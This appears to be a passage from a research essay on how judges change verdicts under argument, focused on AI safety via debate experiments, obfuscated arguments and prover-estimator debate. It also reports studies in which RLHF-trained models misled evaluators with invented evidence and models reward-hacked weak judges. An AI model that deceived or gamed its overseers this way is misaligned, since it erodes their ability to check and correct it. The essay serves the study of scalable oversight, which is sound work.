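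Different expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Their answers were much closer when the question covered 1,000 years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or human well-being. A large part of the dispute was therefore about timing, and a study limited to extinction by 2100 would not have shown this agreement.

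The institute also found differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of real systems behaving dangerously. Eight weeks of debate may do little to change people's minds if they distrust the type of argument the other side makes.

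### When both sides read the same evidence

Another explanation is that people judge evidence by whether it supports what they already believe, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave descriptions of two studies to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. One study suggested that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and reported that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their original opinion.

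Later researchers have questioned the second result. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how much their opinions had changed, but people may not know this about themselves. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, participants again said their views had become more extreme, but direct measurements of their attitudes showed little sign of it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three survey experiments with much larger samples and reported in 2020 that they found no evidence of people's views moving in the opposite direction from the information they received.

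Judging unwelcome evidence more harshly can also be reasonable. Suppose a study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study reports the truth 90% of the time, and a worthless one does so 50% of the time. Anna is 90% sure that a policy works, Ben thinks there is a 10% chance, and the study reports that it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, Anna should give the study a 26% chance of being sound, and Ben 62%. Both should still become less confident in the policy, with Anna falling to 79% and Ben to about 5%. If a similar study then reports that the policy works, they will return to 90% and 10%.

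Mixed evidence can therefore leave two reasonable people as far apart as before, even though each thinks the other's favourite study is the weaker one. It doesn't push them further apart in this example, so polarization would need another explanation. The forecasters' estimates stayed about where they were or moved slightly closer together, so their disagreement doesn't by itself show that either side reasoned badly.

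### Missing evidence or no common verdict?

Unlike funding decisions, many forecasts are eventually settled by events. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AI achieving gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025, which ended that disagreement without further debate. Events will also settle whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, but the answer may come too late to be useful.

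Researchers can get earlier clues by checking whose short-term predictions were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions settled by 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Across four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. But the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, and neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

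People who had made more accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about long-term risks. The long-term question may still have an answer, because success in predicting the price of hydrogen may be a poor guide to someone's judgement of human extinction. More of the tournament's questions, including some about advanced AI, will be settled in 2030 and may be a better test.

With grant applications, it is less clear what evidence could settle a disagreement. A funder can count citations years later, but a reviewer who values bold ideas could reasonably object that citations measure popularity. If reviewers disagree about what makes research valuable, they might rank a project differently even if they knew everything about it. Reviewers who agree on the criteria may also choose differently. In the Volkswagen trial, according to Benson Marshall and colleagues, the panel and the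 applicants both gave the most weight to originality, yet they chose mostly different proposals.

The forecasting projects can't show whether the process kept people from agreeing, because participants arrived with their opinions formed. A better test of path dependence would randomly assign forecasters with no settled view to spend eight weeks with either sceptics or concerned experts, then eight weeks with the other group. Similar final estimates regardless of the order would suggest that a common verdict is possible. If the estimates depended on which group the forecasters met first, the order of the arguments would have mattered even though everyone heard both sides.

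## How do verdicts change when a judge hears two sides argue?

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Unlike the forecasters who disagreed about AI, the advocates don't have to persuade each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

"AI safety via debate" proposes training two AI agents by having them play a game against each other many times. Both agents see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

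The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie in such a debate than to refute a lie. If that is true, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, and it may hold for only some questions and judges.

The complete case for an answer includes every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply, which may be far too much for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through these arguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go, where a novice can't tell whether an expert's move is good but can count the score at the end. If both players are strong, the loser has already tried the best replies available, so the result of one game is good evidence of how other possible games between them would have ended.

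On this view, reversals during a debate are harmless. The person choosing between Alaska and Bali changed their mind with each new fact about their passport, and might have felt sure after any of them. Irving and colleagues would end the debate only when one agent resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind, however sure the judge feels before then.

### What the theory assumes

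To make this argument precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H reads a question q and the agents' statements, and outputs 1 if the first agent wins and 0 if the second does.

Suppose the first agent makes a statement x and the second replies with y. The first agent can be sure of winning only if some x wins against every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. With more turns, the condition becomes ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a suitable judge H can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Many of them seem far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

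Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are up to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second number is too high and challenges it. Alice now claims two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the first of these. She claims one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12, and Bob challenges 9 to 10. Alice then has to name a prime in that range and says 9, so the judge only has to notice that 9 is 3 × 3.

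Four splits were enough for 16 numbers, and 20 would be enough for a million. But the result assumes optimal play, in which each agent always makes the best available move. If Bob had challenged Alice's correct count for 1 to 8, she could have defended it and won despite her false total. The judge must also get the last step right. If the judge believed that 9 was prime, Alice would win however well Bob played.

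The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it. A dishonest agent might also make an argument so complex that its opponent can't find the flaw. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy, and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

The theorem also doesn't imply that verdicts improve with each round. In the prime-number example, the judge can check that Alice's numbers add up but has no idea who is right until the final split.

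### The first experiments with human judges

The 2018 paper included one small experiment, in which agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them.

The first results with people were disappointing. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, the reading test on which careful readers did much better than hurried ones. An earlier study had found that a single written argument for each of two answers didn't help judges, so Parrish and colleagues paid professional writers to add a counter-argument for each side, with a bonus if the judge chose the answer they were defending. Judges could look at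 the text, and gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each.

Judges who read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the second. Judges who saw only the quotations that went with the arguments were right 74.8% of the time in both rounds. None of these differences was statistically significant.

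In another version, the scoring rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. The share of right answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% in the second round because fewer judges abstained. But it also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% among judges who saw only quotations, so the counter-arguments probably weren't the cause.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed the design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges couldn't read the story at all, but the debaters, mostly members of New York University's debating team, could quote short passages from it, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

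Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remained so after Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges. The consultancies also started later in the project, with a somewhat different mix of people. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

When GPT-4, then a leading AI model, replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated its quotations and was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

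AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) again gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Human judges in Khan's study reached up to 88% accuracy, according to Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' verdicts, which gives some support to the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

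### When judges decide they have heard enough

Michael and colleagues let judges stop whenever they wanted, but deducted points for each extra round. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Before the deduction, a judge who was certain and right scored 0, and one who gave the right answer a 50% probability scored −1.

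The penalty of 0.05 per round was small. A well-calibrated judge can expect a score of about −0.47 when 90% sure and −0.40 when 92% sure, so gaining two percentage points of confidence more than offsets the penalty for one round.

Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0. Each round of debate improved the first part of the score by an average of 0.09, more than the points deducted for it. Each round of consultancy improved it by an average of only 0.01, so judges lost points for rounds that barely helped them. Their average score in consultancies was −1.24, lower than they would have got by answering 50% at the start and ending the conversation. These figures are averages over all rounds, so they don't show whether the third round of a debate improved the score as much as the first.

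Some judges seem to have ended debates too soon. In 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had heard only one round. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, so neither had replied to the other. In another 8%, the judge switched sides and immediately ended the debate, so the debater they had turned against had no chance to respond.

These percentages represent only about six and two debates, respectively, out of about 25 that ended in a wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues classified only the wrong verdicts, so their classification doesn't show how many correct ones came just as quickly. More often, the honest debater failed to use the evidence well (46% of the debates with wrong verdicts) or the judge overlooked a clear argument (38%).

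Michael and colleagues suggest making judges hear at least one more round after the first and whenever they switch sides, so that they could stop only after reaching the same verdict twice in a row. This would catch some hasty reversals, but a judge who had stopped paying attention would easily satisfy the rule.

Overconfidence may also have led judges to stop early. Their stated confidence was off by an average of 11 percentage points after debates and 17 after consultancies. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time. If a judge believes there is a 5% chance of error when it is really 12%, another round will look less useful than it is. Michael and colleagues suggest that the effort of judging another round may also have discouraged judges from continuing.

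### Judges who already have an opinion

People who judge debates about obscure science-fiction stories rarely have prior opinions about them. To study judges who do have prior opinions, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The correct answers came from a dataset of claims that experts had checked against scientific articles.

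Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds of conversation with either two debaters or one consultant. The AI model GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the consultant argued for a randomly chosen side. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant. The published figures imply the following reversals, as shares of all verdicts.

| Judges | Procedure | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Right before → after |
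|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 8.6% | 15.5% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 22.9% | 15.4% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 10.6% | 17.6% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 14.9% | 19.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Mainstream judges corrected no more mistakes after debate than after consultancy, but they abandoned right answers much less often, which accounts for the whole difference between the two procedures in this group.

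When a consultant argued against a judge's answer, the judge gave it up 75% of the time if it was wrong and 51% of the time if it was right. Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but many verdicts still depended on which side the consultant was randomly assigned, which is a form of drift. Debate removes this source of drift because the judge always hears both sides.

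The advantage of debate over consultancy was smaller among sceptics, at 4.7 points, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). But the difference in this advantage between sceptics and mainstream judges could also be due to chance (p = 0.13), so these results don't establish that debate works less well for sceptics. The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, which suggests that a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor guide to their verdicts on these claims.

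Judges' initial confidence may matter more. Among judges whose initial answer was wrong, debate changed the minds of 62% of those with low confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. Consultancy changed the minds of 42% of the high-confidence group, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, worse than if they had always said 50%. After debate, 70% of their verdicts were right, but they scored 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25, because many of the wrong verdicts were too confident.

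### Corrections and new mistakes

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Their human experiments had 507 participants. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

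Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a detail of the topic. Most then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, with three short statements from each side, and answered again. Others questioned a single consultant instead. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so their verdict could not be affected by an earlier one. Some debate readers then discussed the debate and gave a third verdict.

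| Group and step | Judges | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Right before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 22.5% | 20.0% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Debate only | 92 | 4.3% | 20.7% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Human discussion group: debate | 127 | 5.5% | 16.5% | 52.0% → 63.0% |
| Human discussion group: discussion | 127 | 5.5% | 4.7% | 63.0% → 62.2% |
| Discussion with AI models: debate | 105 | 13.3% | 17.1% | 50.5% → 54.3% |
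| Discussion with AI models: discussion | 105 | 5.7% | 8.6% | 54.3% → 57.1% |

Of the 92 people who only read a debate, 19 corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one. Those who started out wrong were more likely to switch (35%) than those who started out right (11%). Because more than half the group happened to start out wrong, its accuracy would have tended to improve even if people had switched at random, but random switching would not explain the difference in rates. People who heard a consultant were about as likely to switch whether they started out wrong (41%) or right (44%).

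The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028). The final accuracy may still be no better than the 50% expected from guessing, because with 92 people the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The three groups that read debates also gained very different amounts (16, 11 and 4 points), although they had all done the same thing up to that point. Combining them gives a steadier estimate. Of 324 people, 58 corrected a mistake and 25 made a new one, which raised accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%.

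Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different detail of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question. That might mean the debate changed their view of the whole topic, but the result wasn't significantly better than chance. Someone who was wrong on the original question and right on the other also hadn't reversed a verdict, because the two questions were different.

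Confidence was a poor sign of improved accuracy. Among people who heard a consultant, confidence rose from 57% to 73%, although their accuracy didn't improve. It rose less, from 58% to 68%, among those who just read a debate. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that they wrote the true and false statements themselves and that no subject experts checked them.

### Discussion and voting after a debate

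Participants in the human discussion group joined an online chat with a few others who had read a debate. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, because seven people gave up a right answer and six corrected a wrong one. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66% to 71%.

The other discussion group talked with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements. Nine people corrected a mistake and six made a new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence also rose by about five points.

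These participants gave three verdicts on the same question. In the human group, 22% changed their answer after the debate and 10% after the discussion. In the group with AI models, the figures were 30% and 14%. Their verdicts may have been settling, or people may have had more to learn from the debate than from the discussion. Nobody was asked to answer again without hearing a new argument, so it is also unclear how many of the reversals would have happened anyway.

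Voting worked better than discussion. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their verdicts without any contact between the members. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

The improvement is roughly what we would expect if the judges made independent mistakes. If three people each have a 58.6% chance of being right, their majority would then be right with probability 0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414, or about 63%. Voting helps only when the typical judge is right more than half the time. Before the debate, when individual accuracy was just under 50%, voting made the groups' verdicts slightly less accurate than an average member's verdict was expected to be. A debate that raises judges' accuracy from just below 50% to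 just above it therefore improves a majority verdict more than an individual one.

In panels of AI judges, discussion counteracted the effect of the debate. Carro and colleagues instructed each model to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the debate moved judges further towards the belief they were given, and discussion then brought the two groups closer together. Judges with the true belief were right 91% of the time at first, 97% after the debate and 85% after discussion. For judges with the false belief, the figures were 11%, 4% and 15%.

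The AI judges were partly following the majority. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When panels had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from several models. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

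### What another round adds

The most direct test of extra rounds of debate is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), but its judges were AI models, so the results may not apply to people. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, either straight after the critic's opening message or after the proposer and critic had also exchanged rebuttals.

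Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the short and full debates led to the same verdict on 94–99% of problems, and neither was detectably more accurate. The critic's first message provided almost all the benefit.

Rebuttals didn't help in the other two combinations either, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it, which limits how much more argument can help. In one combination, they checked the solution themselves in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

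The judges in this experiment could see the whole problem and the proposed solution from the start. Parrish and colleagues' judges could also look at the text, and a second round made little difference there too. In Michael and colleagues' debates, by contrast, each round could reveal up to 1.8% more of a story the judge could not otherwise read. Extra rounds may therefore matter mainly when they provide new evidence. Elasky and colleagues note a similar pattern in earlier research, where debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments also differed in their debaters, their judges and whether the judge could ask questions.

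We know little about how human judges' verdicts change after the second or third round of debate. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. asked for verdicts before and after three rounds, but not in between. Parrish et al. recorded two successive verdicts but reported totals, not how many judges switched. Michael et al. asked the judge for a probability in every round. Those data could show whether judges' beliefs swing back and forth more than they should, but the main results don't report how often judges changed sides at each round.

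Even that count would be hard to interpret, because judges chose when to stop, and those who stayed were probably less sure than those who left. Suppose 80 of 100 judges stop after two rounds, and six of the remaining 20 switch sides in the third. The reversal rate is 30% among those who stayed, but it could be anything from 6% to 86% among all 100, depending on how many of the other 80 would have switched if they had heard the third round. To measure the rate for all judges, researchers would have to set the length of each debate in advance and keep asking for verdicts from judges who thought they had heard enough.

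## Can more argument make a verdict worse?

Unlike extra time, extra argument adds evidence that someone else has chosen, often because it favours their side. Like-minded groups can pool one-sided arguments without meaning to, but an advocate does it on purpose. A judge who hears more from an advocate may therefore end up further from the truth.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. An inspection finds no fault in a good car 80% of the time and in a bad one 50% of the time. A buyer asks for five inspection reports, and the dealer, who has paid for ten, hands over five clean ones. If the buyer treats them as a random sample, each report multiplies the odds that the car is good by 1.6, and the five together raise the probability to 91%. But at least five of ten reports would be clean 99% of the time for a good car and 62% of the time for a bad one, so the buyer should be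 only about 61% sure. The mistake would have been smaller if the buyer had asked for a single report, because the buyer would then have been 62% sure when the right figure was about 50%.

All five reports are honest, and an opponent who could produce the other five would correct the buyer's mistake. This is the main reason to expect debate to work better than hearing one advocate, though an opponent can only expose flaws they can find.

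### A flaw that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that arose when people debated physics questions in front of a judge. A dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with a long argument in which most steps are true, but the conclusion depends on a few false ones. The honest debater has worked out the right answer another way and knows that the argument must contain a mistake, but not where. The best honest reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a step the judge picks to check is almost certainly correct.

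If the long argument were sound, the judge would see nearly the same thing. The dishonest debater would be the one insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere, and every step the judge checked would be correct, instead of almost every step. Barnes and Christiano call the flawed version an obfuscated argument, and they could not find a general way for a judge to tell it from a sound one.

Their simplest example is a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which, and that may take more computing power than anyone has. In the earlier debate about counting primes, by contrast, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count to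 challenge.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that factoring itself would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. Their physics debates are more worrying because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without examining every step. The honest arguments were also long, with two reaching about 30 steps when less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater.

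The honest debater can't always get round this by explaining how they really know the answer. An expert may recognise the answer after solving hundreds of similar problems, and that intuition can be reliable even if they can't break it down into steps a layperson could verify.

### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion requires all of them. The judge thinks it equally likely that every step is true or that exactly one is false. The judge checks the steps in random order and never makes a mistake. If the first k steps checked are all correct, the probability that the whole argument is sound is 1/(2 − k/100).

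| Steps checked, all correct | Chance that these checks would have caught a false step | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 95 | 95% | 95.2% |

Ten correct steps in a row should raise the judge's confidence by less than three percentage points, even if they sound impressive. To be 95% sure, the judge has to check almost the whole argument, which is the work debate was supposed to save.

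The judge does much better if the conclusion can survive a few mistakes. If at least 20 of the 100 steps had to be false for the conclusion to be wrong, ten random checks of an argument for a wrong conclusion would catch at least one false step about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

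### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. In the last round, a human judges a claim simple enough to check directly. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses them when she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

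In a simplified version of the 100-step example, Bob says exactly one step is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she picks a step and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so she gains nothing on average by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

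Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can produce good enough probabilities without much more computing power than Alice. Their bound on the computation he needs grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims in each round, so Alice can split her argument into only a few parts at a time.

Now suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob is the dishonest one. He can give the same answer as before, that exactly one step is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice gains just 0.01 points for exposing him. To guarantee that an honest Alice wins by enough to matter, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume her argument is stable.

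An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is at most ρ times as likely to be wrong as the least reliable of its smaller claims, however the errors are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is 4. One error is enough to make the 100-step argument fail, so its ρ is 100. If each study or step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion about the drug has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, but the 100-step argument could be certain to fail.

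If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the theorem from an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.

### What the protocol doesn't cover

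In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praises the technical work but doesn't think the protocol solves her original examples. She had asked how to recognise sound arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both. She points out that this excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give the mathematical parts of an argument as proofs that a computer can check, and use the protocol for the rest.

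Nobody knows how many important truths have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving expect to find them where many independent pieces of evidence support a claim, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. For instance, ten newspaper articles based on one press release might look like ten independent sources.

The theory also assumes that Alice and Bob have similar knowledge and abilities. Irving acknowledges in the comments that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. The guarantee applies to average results over many questions, not every verdict, and it doesn't protect against systematic mistakes by human judges.

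Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to use the protocol on reading questions. Their small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) didn't learn to play either role well. In a sample debate, Bob's estimates stayed near 50%, and Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The experiment never got as far as testing obfuscated arguments, and Guan and Hou don't regard it as a refutation of the theory.

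### More claims than anyone can check

A judge may hear too many claims to check them all, even when each one is easy to check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three experiments in which almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with AI models that were randomly assigned different instructions on how to persuade. Instructions that led to more factual claims also tended to change people's opinions more. The instructions may also have changed other things, such as tone, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference.

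*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides more direct evidence. AI was more persuasive than human experts, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers restricted how much information it could deliver. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, so the effect isn't limited to AI.

People can be persuaded without being misled, and most political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong. But in the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Someone who hears 20 claims in ten minutes has 30 seconds to consider each one, and may judge the strength of the case by the number of claims.

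### Answers trained to win approval

AI developers often train language models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually they train a second model to imitate people's ratings, then train the first to get high ratings from it. This could teach the language model to give correct answers, or just answers that sound correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators judged answers to reading questions from QuALITY. They saw the story, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide. Ten students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Training barely improved the model's accuracy but made the evaluators' verdicts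 much worse.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained, although they had the story in front of them. They tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on the programming task evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and its evidence, some of it invented,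 was more convincing.

Later work has cast doubt on how much these results reveal about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process had cut most of the stories so short that about 87% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards never saw the story. The model in training therefore had little to learn except how to sound right.

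When they fixed these problems in one of the two reading experiments and used a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and rising reward no longer came with falling accuracy. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. The original results are still good evidence that a few minutes' checking is a poor defence against arguments optimized to convince, but much weaker evidence that standard training produces such arguments.

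### Research that confirms a mistake

More time and access to outside sources might help people resist a persuasive wrong answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 people and 48 difficult questions about surgery, law and an invented language called Lojban. Participants chose between two answers, saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received AI-written questions to guide their research.

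Participants were right 73% of the time with the guidance and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people could question an AI model before answering. They were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read a short argument for each side. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

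After their online research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some said this was because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing should reassure people more if they are likely to notice mistakes. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and people never find a false contradiction. Finding nothing should then raise their confidence to 94% if they would notice 80% of its mistakes, but only to 79% if they would notice 20%. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

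The research had some value. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right. On average, they also gave the right answer a higher probability after the research than before, but because most of GPT-4's answers were right, growing more confident in all of them would also have raised that average.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people discussed factual questions with an AI model. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They probably asked more about questions they found difficult, so this doesn't show that longer conversations caused mistakes.

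### Limiting the length of arguments

If the sheer amount of argument sways judges, one remedy is to limit it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval eventually rose while the solutions became less accurate. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

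This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the criticism. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept training stable but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. An honest debater in one of Barnes and Christiano's physics debates might need more than 30 steps, so the limit would be an even bigger problem there.

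When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself, it judged better if an additional round let the solver reply to the critic. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. These results come from an AI judge and problems with definite answers, so human judges might need different limits on argument, especially for questions of value.

The experiments also give reason to doubt that accurate criticism is naturally persuasive. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. The model improved only slowly at this, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task.

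### When more argument should help

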